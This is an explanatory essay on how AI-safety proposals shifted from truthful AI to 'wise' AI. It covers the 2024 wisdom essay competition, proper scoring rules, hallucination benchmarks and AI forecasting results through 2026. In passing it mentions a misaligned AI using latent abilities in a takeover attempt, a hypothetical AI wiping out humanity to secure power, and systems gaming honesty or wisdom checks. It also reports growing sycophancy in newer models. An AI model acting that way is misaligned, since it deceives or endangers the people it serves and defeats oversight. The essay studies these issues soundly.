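# From truthful AI to wise AI: the change of target in proposals for AI that improves reasoning

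## How the proposals moved from truthful AI to wise AI

Some researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping advanced AI from doing large-scale harm, want to use AI to improve how people and institutions reason. They have in mind systems that forecast events, check claims, sort through evidence and advise people on difficult decisions. Every such plan needs a target, meaning the quality that developers should train into a system and that other people can look for when they judge it. One prominent proposal in 2021 was to make truthfulness the target. A truthful system avoids stating falsehoods. Researchers often want systems to be calibrated as well, so that claims made with 70% confidence come true about 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level of confidence. By 2024 some of the people behind the 2021 proposal were also asking for "wise" AI.

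The change took place in a small circle, mostly through blog posts, a prize competition and an online research programme.

### Truthful AI

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) appeared a year before the release of ChatGPT, when few people relied on machine-written text. Its eight authors worried about what would happen once people did. A system built to sell products might pick whichever statements made a sale likely, and one system could tell personalised falsehoods to millions of people. They wanted a standard that outside bodies could enforce, and they chose truthfulness over honesty. An honest system says only what it believes, so an evaluator has to find out what the system believes. Training can undermine this test, because a system rewarded for a falsehood has an incentive to start believing it. To judge truthfulness, an evaluator compares the statement with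 the world. Since no system can be right every time, the paper proposed a ban on "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI system of the day should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. It also described truthfulness as a "clearer and narrower objective than alignment", the wider problem of building AI that is motivated to help people achieve their goals.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, one of the eight, ran the 2024 competition on wisdom and philosophy. Lukas Finnveden, another of the eight, wrote two essays that year on what is now called AI for epistemics, meaning AI built to help people and institutions find out what is true and reason well.

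### AI for epistemics and differential development

In January 2024, Finnveden's *Project ideas* listed work that could make AI help public reasoning and keep it from becoming a tool of mass persuasion. He argued that very few people want a misaligned AI to seize power, so most of the danger comes from people underestimating a risk that turns out to be real. Excellent and trusted analysis of that risk would therefore reduce the danger. He wanted the same kind of help with other questions, such as how nations could coordinate during very fast AI progress and how people should treat digital minds.

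Finnveden argued that this work should not wait for better AI to help with it, because nobody knows whether AI will become good at analysing a problem before or after it becomes capable enough to cause that problem. Proponents of differential development accept that many capabilities are advancing at once and try to change the order in which they arrive by putting extra work into the protective ones. Finnveden wanted AI's ability to answer important questions correctly to improve faster than its ability to produce risky new technology, in which he included faster AI research. He preferred methods that draw out abilities a model already has over methods that add new ones, because a misaligned system could use its latent abilities in a takeover attempt, while drawing them out shows people what the system can do and lets them use those abilities.

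The weak point of the idea is that speeding up one kind of ability may also speed up the others. Finnveden addressed this in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?*, published on 23 August 2024 by Forethought, a research organisation. He distinguished "understanding", whose main examples were forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy, from "building", which included coding, AI research and robotics. He argued that building usually gives better feedback, since a program either runs or fails. It is also easier to model precisely with mathematics, easier to split into specialised parts, and less political. Techniques for coping with poor feedback and political bias should therefore help understanding more than building. He granted exceptions to all four differences, and he suspected, without being confident, that the world would be safer if understanding got ahead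 of building.

He added a condition he called durability. Extra work is worth little if more computing power would solve the problem anyway, or if companies already have strong commercial reasons to solve it. That rules out a lot of work, including most efforts to make AI systems better general-purpose agents.

The January list already included philosophy alongside forecasting, because decisions depend on ideas about what ought to happen as well as on predictions of what will. An important difference for any target is that forecasts have ground truth, an answer that someone can know independently of the system and check its output against, while many parts of philosophy have none. Finnveden hoped that researchers could find ways of reasoning that work on questions with checkable answers and then apply them to questions without, but he reported no experiment that had done this.

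His plans still included truthfulness in August, when he wanted independent evaluators to publish what share of an AI system's statements were clearly true, debatable or clearly false. Cotton-Barratt had called for essays on wisdom four months earlier, so work on truthfulness and work on wisdom overlapped.

### The competition on the automation of wisdom and philosophy

On 16 April 2024, Cotton-Barratt (2024) and AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, offered $25,000 in prizes in *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*. Cotton-Barratt reasoned that the world's direction depends on people's choices, that those choices depend on the best thinking available, and that AI will do a growing share of the thinking.

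Cotton-Barratt defined "wisdom" roughly as "thinking/planning which is good at avoiding large-scale errors". His example of something smart but unwise was a plan in which each step follows cleverly from the last, but which loses sight of its purpose and ends up working against it. He also considered it wise to notice a bad assumption built into an old way of dividing up a subject. He used "philosophy" to mean trying to find answers by thinking when nobody can observe them, which he took to be close to the academic sense. He held both definitions loosely, writing of helping people to take "wise actions (whatever that means)", and was unsure whether he was describing one topic or two.

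He named four threats, which come from crossing people and AI systems with bad actions and bad philosophy:

- Unwise human actions are choices that people predictably come to regret. Cotton-Barratt expected more of them as AI creates situations in which experience is a poor guide, and thought that trusted automated advice could reduce their number.
- Human philosophical errors are mistaken views that lead to mistaken decisions, for example about whether AI systems are conscious or have rights.
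- Unwise AI actions are rare but damaging things that a clever system might do. In his extreme case an AI system wipes out humanity to secure its own power and later, on reflection, wishes it had not.
- AI philosophical errors would matter most if superintelligent systems were running the world. His example was acausal trade, a kind of bargaining between parties who cannot communicate but can reason about what the other would do. A system could err badly by engaging in it if the idea makes no sense, or by refusing if it does.

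Cotton-Barratt declined to say which threat worried him most because he thought the whole area needed more exploration. He also considered the objection that automating wisdom is just another way of making AI more capable. He replied "Maybe!" and then appealed to differential development. He argued that at any given level of general cleverness, a system's capacity for wisdom could keep up or fall behind, and he feared a world in which it fell behind. He left open how anyone would widen or narrow the gap between cleverness and wisdom, and asked for further analysis of that question.

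Entrants had until 14 July to submit writing in any format, as long as it hadn't been published before 2024, though Cotton-Barratt mainly expected essays of 500 to 5,000 words. They could use AI if they disclosed how. He suggested questions in four categories: the automation of wisdom, the automation of philosophy, "Thinking ahead" (such as which parts of the research people will have to do themselves) and "Ecosystems" (institutions, incentives and what would justify trust in an AI system's advice). Some questions concerned measurement, such as how to build metrics for good thinking and what a "science of philosophy" would look like if it tested models on new questions while holding back the ground truth.

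He named five judges. Andreas Stuhlmüller runs Elicit, a company that builds AI for scientific reasoning. Linh Chi Nguyen works on the decision theories of AI systems. Brad Saad is a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, and David Manley is a philosopher at the University of Michigan. The fifth was Wei Dai, whose notes on how philosophy makes progress Finnveden had recommended in January. The judges were to ask whether an entry dealt with an important part of the subject, had good analysis or new ideas, was clearly written and suitably careful about its claims, and offered something to build on.

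The competition received 90 entries, according to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* (28 October 2024). Dai had withdrawn from formal judging because of timing, leaving four judges. Rudolf Laine won $7,000 for essays that connect wisdom with amortised optimisation (solving a problem by applying past data and computation), Thane Ruthenis $6,000 for proposed definitions of wisdom and philosophy, Chris Leong $4,000 for essays on training wise systems, and Gabriel Recchia $3,000 for a short case for building datasets. Ten more entries won $500 each, including Oscar Delaney's *Tentatively against making AIs 'wise'*, which disputed the competition's premise.

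| | Prizes in the April call | Prizes in October |
|---|---|---|
| First | $10,000 | $7,000 (Laine) |
| Second | $5,000 | $6,000 (Ruthenis) |
| Other large prizes | 4 × $2,000, one for each category | $4,000 (Leong), $3,000 (Recchia) |
| Runners-up | 4 × $500 | 10 × $500 |
| Total | $25,000 for 10 entries | $25,000 for 14 entries |

The organisers changed the prize schedule because the judges agreed more on which four entries were best than on their order. They divided $20,000 among the four according to the judges' average views. They also dropped the category prizes because many entries fitted several categories and people sorted them differently. They split the remaining $5,000 into ten small prizes because this would do more good than a few larger ones.

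AI Impacts published the judges' criticism alongside their praise, and the judges reached different views of the subject. Saad had been somewhat sceptical of wisdom as a research direction but came to think it deserved more work. Manley was impressed by the practical ideas for improving human reasoning but wondered whether wisdom was "the right concept to focus on". Stuhlmüller thought the area needed a great deal of work and found no essay that directly addressed some of the best questions in the call, especially those under "Thinking ahead" and "Ecosystems".

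### An attempt to build a subfield

Leong went furthest in trying to turn the competition's theme into a continuing line of research. He offered a project called "Wise AI Advisers via Imitation Learning" for the January to April 2025 edition of AI Safety Camp, a three-month online programme in which teams work on projects proposed by a lead. He wanted to pick people "who we subjectively feel to be wise" and train AI advisors to copy examples of their behaviour. These advisors would leave the decisions and actions to people. Leong suggested that debate between systems, or trees of cooperating agents, could then strengthen the result. He also hoped for a feedback loop in which the advisors make people wiser and those people supply better training material for the next advisors.

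The plan avoids defining wisdom by relying on the judgement of whoever picks the people, which makes it easy to start but hard to check. The team produced something more preliminary than planned. AI Safety Camp lists four members, Leong, Matt Hampton, Chris Cooper and Richard Kroon. It describes their work as exploring why AI wisdom is necessary as a research direction and proposing next steps, and does not mention a trained advisor in its summary.

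On 29 May 2025 Leong announced a weekly series of posts, *Wise AI Wednesdays*, hoping that a regular schedule would help establish wise AI as a subfield of AI safety. On 5 June he posted a list of possible projects, and on 12 June he pointed readers back to Cotton-Barratt's call, which he thought people had overlooked. The series covered wise AI "or something adjacent like AI for Epistemics", with a special interest in advisors rather than agents that act in the world themselves, and included some older posts. Leong then continued the work in a summer research fellowship, which ERA Fellowship's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* lists under the title "The Case for Wise AI Advisors". Another fellowship that year, on AI for human reasoning, had wider aims and more participants.

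All of this amounts to only one prize fund of $25,000, a team of four and a series of posts. It shows that a group of people had adopted a new word, but not whether they had also adopted a better target.

### What makes a target clear

Evans and colleagues recommended truthfulness partly because they found it clear. Whether wisdom is clearer or vaguer than truthfulness depends on what clarity means, and four things seem to matter.

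A target is clear if everyone who applies its definition sorts cases the same way. Cotton-Barratt defined wisdom, but Jordan Arel's *Designing Artificial Wisdom*, one of the prize-winning entries, puts that definition beside another, "having good terminal goals and sub-goals". A system that avoided every large blunder in pursuit of a terrible goal would be wise by the first definition and unwise by the second. Truthfulness is imprecise too, since someone has to decide when a statement was "unacceptably" likely to be false.

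Evaluators also need a way to recognize success. They can check a factual statement against the world and a forecast against what happens, but a large-scale error may take years to become apparent, and an avoided error may leave no trace.

Agreement among judges is another test, and it matters most where nobody can observe the answer. The competition offers a little evidence. Its judges largely agreed on the top four entries and less on the ranking, though they were grading essays about wisdom rather than wise advice. Standards of truthfulness also need judges, and Evans and colleagues feared that political interests might capture the bodies that decide what counts as true and use the standard for censorship or propaganda.

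Finally, a target should be hard to game, meaning that a system can't easily score well without having the quality people wanted. Evans and colleagues passed over honesty partly because a system could pass an honesty check by coming to believe its own falsehoods. Delaney's entry suggests how wisdom could be gamed too. On his account, wise intuitions are easy to state but hard to justify, so other people have to take them on faith, which makes them easy to fake.

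## Truthfulness and calibration, and how they are scored

Evans and colleagues could call truthfulness a clear target partly because its definition fits in one line and, unlike that of honesty, doesn't refer to a system's beliefs. They also called a system "undeluded" if all its beliefs are true, so a system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful.

A system that believes nothing and states nothing satisfies all three definitions, so developers have to require answers as well as accuracy. Evans and colleagues reserved "honest" for complete honesty, which they thought might be achievable, and used "truthful" more loosely for a system that rarely states falsehoods.

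### Errors, misleading truths and empty forecasts

Suppose a system learned from text that ends in June, and a minister resigns in July. If the system still names her as the minister in September, its answer is honest but false. To decide whether the answer is also negligent, Evans and colleagues would ask what information the system had access to, how well AI at the time could understand the subject, and how strict the standards are in that field. The error would be hard to excuse if the system could have searched the web.

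Evans and colleagues describe a company spokesperson who sincerely repeats a claim that other staff know is false, so the company has lied even though she has been honest. They expected that future AI might consist of tangled networks of systems in which nobody could say which part held a belief. A truthfulness standard could still make the company that built such a network responsible for its output.

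Suppose a buyer asks a car dealer's chatbot whether a car has ever been in an accident, and the chatbot replies that the car passed its last inspection. The reply is true and may well match the system's beliefs, but it misleads the buyer. Evans and colleagues wanted AI systems to avoid this too. They called a system "broadly truthful" if it doesn't mislead people with true statements, is clear and mostly cooperative, and is well calibrated and open about the limits of its knowledge. They decided that this notion was too vague to enforce, so their 2021 proposal narrowed the target to avoiding falsehoods, which left out calibration.

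They hoped users could recover some of the difference by asking more questions, a method they called truthfulness amplification. A user might ask the system whether they would change their mind after spending a day looking into the question on their own. A misleading system would then have to admit the problem, refuse to answer or state an outright falsehood. The method works only if the system knows enough to answer such questions and people distrust systems that refuse.

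Calibration differs from both properties because it belongs to a set of forecasts. A single wrong forecast made at 70% is almost no evidence of whether a forecaster is calibrated. Full calibration requires forecasts to match frequencies at every level of confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) takes this requirement from the statistician A. P. Dawid, who wrote about it in 1982.

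A forecaster can meet this requirement without being useful. In a town where it rains on 20 days out of 100, Ann forecasts a 20% chance of rain every morning. Ben says 80% on 20 mornings, and it rains on 16 of them. He says 5% on the other 80, and it rains on 4 of them. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Ben's forecasts help people decide when to take an umbrella.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Let p be the probability that a forecaster reports for some event, and let o be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950, is the squared difference:

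Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. As *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, explains, the score runs from 0 to 1, and someone who answers 0.5 to every question gets 0.25. The logarithmic score, also lower for better forecasts in this form, looks only at the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Log score = −ln(p) if the event happens, and −ln(1 − p) if it does not

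Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If the forecaster's real belief is q, the expected score for reporting p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change the last term, q(1 − q), which reflects how uncertain the event is. Only (p − q)² depends on the report, and it is zero when p equals q. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 and reports 0.7 has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Reporting 0.9 instead adds (0.2)² = 0.04 and brings the expected score to 0.25, the same as reporting 0.5. The expected log score is −q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and setting its slope to zero again gives p = q.

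Even a scoring rule that looks reasonable can reward forecasters for misstating their confidence. If the penalty is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who is 70% sure does best by claiming certainty.

| Report, when the real belief is 0.7 | Expected Brier score | Expected log score | Expected plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | **0.21** | **0.61** | 0.42 |
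| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | **0.30** |

The bottom row also shows where the two proper rules differ. The largest possible penalty is 1 under the Brier score, but under the log score the penalty for being certain and wrong has no limit.

Proper scores also distinguish Ann from Ben. Her expected Brier score is 0.16 and his is 0.07. The Brier score equals miscalibration, minus resolution, plus the uncertainty of the events themselves. Neither forecaster has any miscalibration, and uncertainty is 0.16 for both because they forecast the same weather. The gap comes from resolution, which measures how well a forecaster separates days when the event is likely from days when it isn't. Ann's resolution is 0 and Ben's is 0.09.

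A low Brier score may simply mean that the questions were easy. If an event happens 2% of the time, anyone who always predicts 2% will score about 0.02. For this reason, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which tests language models on 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, compares every model with a reference forecaster that always predicts the base rate.

### Scores as a training signal

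Language models already learn from a proper scoring rule in pretraining, when developers train them to predict large amounts of text by lowering their log score. Kalai and colleagues show why this tends to produce calibration. If a model gave too much probability to a group of texts, scaling that probability down would lower the score, so errors this easy to correct should be gone once training settles. The paper reprints a chart of GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice questions, on which the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after later reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the outputs they prefer.

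This calibration is about text, and Kalai and colleagues prove that it leads to false statements. Some facts follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of people who are not famous. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, they expect the pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. They think finished systems can avoid false statements by declining to answer. For example, a system that looked up a fixed list of answers, used a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never make anything up.

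Developers can also train a model on forecasts about the world, scoring each forecast once the outcome is known and making the kinds that scored well more likely. This needs a great many questions, so Finnveden recommended in an essay for Forethought that AI systems write the questions and settle them automatically. Companies that sell AI forecasts also use past events. They give a system only the information that was available on some past date, have it forecast events that have since been settled, and change its instructions until it does better. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes this as wiping the bot's memory, which no human forecaster can do. The method depends on keeping later information from the system, since a system that has already seen the outcome isn't forecasting.

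Most questions people ask a chatbot don't call for a forecast, and the training signal for answering them usually comes from people who compare answers. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), these raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, and the model learns their preference. Raters who favor confidence are in effect using an improper scoring rule.

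### Benchmarks that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, mainly argue that ordinary benchmarks also reward guessing over admitting ignorance. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model never scores higher by abstaining. If it guesses a stranger's birthday, for example, it has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, and if it admits ignorance it has none. They checked ten widely used evaluations and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, though its rubric might still rank an admission of ignorance below a decent answer containing invented details.

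OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got slightly more answers right than gpt-5-thinking-mini but nearly three times as many wrong. The lower rows of the table are calculated from OpenAI's percentages.

| Per 100 SimpleQA questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
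|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| No answer | 52 | 1 |
| Score if wrong answers cost nothing | 22 | 24 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 1 point | −4 | −51 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 9 points | −212 | −651 |

Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to state a confidence target t, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. An answer that has probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50% and 9 points for a target of 90%. This method is coarser than a proper scoring rule, because it shows only whether the model's confidence passed a threshold. Its practical advantage is that the model can answer in ordinary sentences without stating a probability.

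They admit that the choice of target is somewhat arbitrary, since the ideal penalty would depend on how much a mistake harms a particular user. They also think that adding more tests for invented answers will achieve little while the tests that decide a model's public ranking still reward guessing, so they propose changing how those tests are scored.

### Disputed facts and slow answers

Every method so far needs somebody to know the answer eventually. Evans and colleagues gave the effect of minimum wages on unemployment as an example of a question on which informed people confidently contradict one another without making obvious mistakes. They suggested that evaluators treat an overconfident answer to such a question as negligent and accept any suitably tentative answer. By this standard, a system could even suggest that the Earth is flat, as long as it added that almost every scientist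 disagrees.

Under this proposal, evaluators can avoid ruling on the dispute, but they then grade whether a claim's tone fits the state of the debate instead of whether the claim is true. Evans and colleagues also saw a risk that systems would caveat everything heavily, and they relied on users' annoyance to prevent this. Evaluators would still have to decide which questions count as disputed, and doubts about whether truthfulness is a neutral standard begin with that decision.

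Forecasts have a different weakness, which is that they are scored late. On ForecastBench, a continuously updated test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, a new system must wait 50 days for a place on the main leaderboard, which is a relatively short delay. A forecast about the middle of the century can't be scored in time to be useful for training. Some forecasts can never be scored. For example, a forecast of what will happen to crime if a city cuts its police budget can't be checked if the city leaves the budget alone.

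### Factual accuracy in 2026

In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tested whether language models repeat common false beliefs. The test suited models of that time such as GPT-3, released by OpenAI in 2020, which would tell users that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Kalai and colleagues report that later training methods have reduced errors of this kind, and TruthfulQA is now mainly of historical interest. Models still make up answers about obscure facts, and newer tests focus on this more persistent problem.

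OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* sorted answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted, which showed how often a model declined to answer as well as how much it knew. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025. Its main index subtracts wrong answers from right ones on a scale from −100 to +100, much as Kalai and colleagues would with a confidence target of 50%. The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model failed to get right. A model can lower this rate by admitting ignorance instead of answering wrongly. At the launch, xAI's Grok 4 answered the most questions correctly, while Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, 28%, less than a third of the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.

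Scores have risen quickly since then:

- In spring 2026 Artificial Analysis listed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 33. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model, with 57% of answers correct, but it came third with 20, which implies that it got more than a third of the questions wrong.
- In September GPT-6 Astra led with 44, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 43, according to Artificial Analysis.
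- By November Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, and Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy at 68%, according to Artificial Analysis. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) notes that this was a new version of the test, so part of the rise since September may come from the change.

The September list also shows why the hallucination rate can mislead on its own. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, presumably because it declined to answer almost everything. A system that never speaks would count as truthful for the same reason.

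These tests use deliberately hard questions, unlike those in everyday use. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok every day for ten weeks from mid-July. The Turkish news outlet TRT Haber, in *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, reports that the chatbots were usually right and resisted well-established misinformation. Most of their mistakes were outdated facts or careless errors. On 15 September DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, though Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Gemini calculated how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of the year by subtracting July's arrivals from a running total, without also subtracting those of 1 August, which the total included. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris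 Morris, thought the real problem was that the chatbots gave right, outdated and wrong answers in the same confident tone. That is a failure of calibration, which counting correct answers would not reveal.

UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* summarises an analysis, reported by *Nature*, in which researchers retested 20 models for 50 traits described in earlier papers. The newest models almost never cited papers that do not exist, and nearly half of the traits had mostly disappeared, but the tendency to approve of whatever the user prefers had grown stronger. The researchers published the analysis as a blog post without peer review.

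### Forecasting in 2026

Forecasting is the area that has proper scores, ground truth and human competitors, and AI has improved at it faster than most people expected. AI forecasters are usually compared with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. *Foresight Arena* (2026) collects early results from ForecastBench, in which superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096, the general public 0.121, and the best language model 0.136, or 0.122 when it could see the crowd's forecast.

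Scores like these can't be compared across different sets of questions. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi and put superforecasters at 0.15 to 0.20 on similar questions. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.227, not much better than answering 0.5 every time. The paper also found the models less well calibrated than superforecasters, and treated calibration, more than forecasting ability itself, as their particular weakness.

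ForecastBench adjusts scores for question difficulty, then converts them to a Brier Index. *The copier line*, a critical analysis of the leaderboard, gives the formula as (1 − √score) × 100. Epoch AI explains that an uninformed guess has an index of 50 and a perfect record has an index of 100.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has compared a team of the best bots with a team of professional forecasters on the same questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) lists the results for four quarters, where a negative score means that the bots did worse. The bots scored −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024, then −8.9, −17.7 and, in the second quarter of 2025, −20.0, so they showed no sign of catching up. In February 2026 Metaculus said that the professionals were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

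In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from Cassi AI, and others from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system uses language models to break a question into smaller ones, search for recent information and make separate forecasts, which another model combines. It was also the first system to rank above the median superforecaster on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The institute considers those questions a better test of judgement than the ones it generates from databases, where AI can look up more figures.

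Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the matter, had objected to earlier claims of parity. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) put the superforecasters' Brier score on market questions at about 0.039 and the best AI's at about 0.059, and noted that three of four DeepMind models that had ranked above superforecasters in March had dropped below them by April. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reported other problems that superforecasters raised in a survey. They said that the human forecasts date from a single round in 2024, so AI systems now face entirely different questions from the ones the humans answered, and that with so many entries, one will eventually beat the human score by luck. The institute concedes that its comparison grows less reliable with time, and it plans a new human round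 for autumn 2026. Its July results fairly support a claim of parity, but not of superiority.

Forecasting competitions provide similar evidence. The Hindustan Times article reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, with other AIs in second and fifth place. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the competing companies, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches, because entrants do not face one another under strict conditions. He doubted AI forecasters a year earlier, but now thinks that judgement matters less than he used to believe. People often use it as a shortcut when analysis would take too long, he says, and an AI system can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. He still finds the systems too confident at times.

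It is also unclear how much the forecasts add to what markets already predict. Anyone who copies a good prediction market's price will be well calibrated and score well without adding any information. In June 2026 the forecasting firm Vaticinus published an unreviewed preprint whose title gives its finding, *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026). It covers 25 rounds of ForecastBench and finds no improvement with scale. In the one round with released human forecasts, superforecasters added far more. The preprint predates the July results, and the firm sells its own forecasts, but it is right to separate scoring well from adding information, because a decision-maker who can already see the market price needs forecasts that add to it.

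Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post from November 2026, accepts that AI now equals or beats the best people on ordinary forecasting questions and examines how far that success extends. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, such as "if this happens, how likely is that?" Experts there expect gradual improvement and still rate the systems below top superforecasters. Causal questions are harder to grade because nobody can rerun history with one decision changed. The institute's researchers are therefore testing systems on Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can load a saved position, change one thing and play on.

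Both people and AI systems have forecast AI progress poorly. The post's example is a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. Some of the experts attribute such misses to a single run of correlated errors, while others suspect that the usual method of starting from historical base rates does not work for AI.

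## Why truthful and calibrated answers were judged not to be enough

AI systems can now answer many factual questions correctly and forecast ordinary events about as well as the best people. An official who believed every one of those answers could still make a disastrous decision, and disastrous decisions were what worried the people who began to ask for wise AI in 2024. Their reasons appear in several places, mainly in Cotton-Barratt's call for essays and in the essay that Finnveden wrote for Forethought. Together they amount to an argument with four premises:

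1. A truthful system answers what people ask, and it can stay silent about everything else.
2. A plan can consist entirely of sound steps and still defeat its own purpose.
3. The categories in which someone puts a question can be mistaken, and a correct answer then repeats the mistake.
4. Some of the most important questions never resolve, so nobody can score the answers.

If all four are true, developers need some target besides truthfulness and calibration.

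### The question nobody asked

Suppose a city official asks an AI system whether a new metro tunnel will finish on time, and the system gives it a 90% chance. The system is well calibrated, and the official approves the tunnel. But the route runs under an old district, and there is a 5% chance that the digging will make buildings sink, which would cost the city 1,000 million euros. If that doesn't happen, the city gains 10 million. The expected value, meaning the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities, is

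0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 9.5 − 50 = −40.5

The tunnel's expected loss is 40.5 million euros, even though the answer that persuaded the official was truthful and calibrated. The system might even have had information about the ground and would have answered "5%" if anyone had asked.

A "broadly truthful" system, as Evans and colleagues use the term, would probably have mentioned the buildings. The call for wise AI therefore partly revives a notion that they set aside as too vague to enforce.

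Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, concludes that a good record on yes-or-no forecasts need not lead to good results. He retells a story about a trader whose boss asks whether the market will go up. The trader confidently says yes, and the boss is angry to discover that he has bet on a fall. The trader sees no contradiction, because although a rise is more likely, a fall could be so large that betting on one pays better on average.

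### Sound steps and mistaken categories

Suppose a health ministry wants patients to wait less in emergency departments, and it measures waits from registration. An AI system truthfully tells the ministry that hospitals decide when to register patients, and that registering them only once a doctor is free would shorten the recorded wait and cost almost nothing. The ministry adopts the plan. The recorded wait falls as predicted, but patients now wait in the car park before they are registered. Each step served the one before it, but everyone forgot about the patients. Cotton-Barratt had plans like this in mind when he contrasted wisdom with cleverness.

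A plan made of sound steps can also fail because small risks compound. If a plan has ten steps and each has an independent 95% chance of working, the whole plan has only about a 60% chance. A calibrated AI would account for this if somebody asked about the whole plan. Its answer would also have exposed the ministry's mistake if somebody had asked whether patients would see a doctor sooner.

Mistaken categories are harder to catch, because the person asking usually takes them for granted. Taleb objects to yes-or-no questions about whether there will be a "collapse" or a "disaster". He compares them to health insurance that pays the same lump sum to anyone who is "very ill", whatever the illness. The simplification does little harm with quantities that cluster around an average, such as people's heights, since most people who pass a high threshold only just pass it. Losses from wars, earthquakes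 and market crashes have fat tails, which means that extreme values are far more common than a bell curve would suggest. When such a loss passes a threshold K, it may pass it by a wide margin. If the chance of exceeding K shrinks in proportion to K to the power −α, the average size of the losses above K is

K × α / (α − 1)

One of Taleb's illustrations uses α = 1.15, which makes the average almost eight times the threshold. If the city's losses followed this pattern, and the 5% referred to a loss of *at least* 1,000 million, the average loss would be about 7,670 million and the expected value of the tunnel would be about −374 million instead of −40.5 million. A forecaster who gave a 5% chance to a loss of at least 1,000 million would still be perfectly calibrated.

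### Questions that never resolve

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified the superforecasters, answered criticism of this kind from Taleb and others. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) explains that American intelligence agencies sponsored the forecasting tournaments to improve analysts' judgement about events in the near future. The organisers chose questions that would resolve quickly, about events that experts gave a 10% to 90% chance of happening. On more than 400 such questions, Tetlock's programme had Brier scores 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors, which included a prediction market of analysts with access to classified information.

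Few of the catastrophes that worry people in AI safety make suitable questions of this sort. Tetlock and colleagues expect, on statistical grounds, that their methods will help less as events become rarer, though nobody knows how quickly the benefit disappears. They also repeat, without disputing it, their critics' complaint that it may take centuries to find out who is well calibrated about such events. Suppose, for example, that one forecaster puts the yearly chance of some catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%. The first forecast implies about a 61% chance of fifty years without the catastrophe and the second about 95%, so fifty such years would be only weak evidence for the second forecast over the first.

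Even when a rare event resolves, the usual scores are a weak guide to which errors matter. If the real chance of sinking buildings is 5% and a system reports 0.5%, its expected Brier score worsens by only about 0.002, a twentieth of the penalty for reporting 90% when the real chance is 70%. Yet at 0.5% the tunnel appears to gain about 5 million euros on average, so the error reverses the decision. Tetlock and colleagues suggest using the logarithmic score for rare events because it penalizes such errors far more heavily. This improves the training signal, but only for events that resolve.

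### What a calibrated forecaster can do with the right questions

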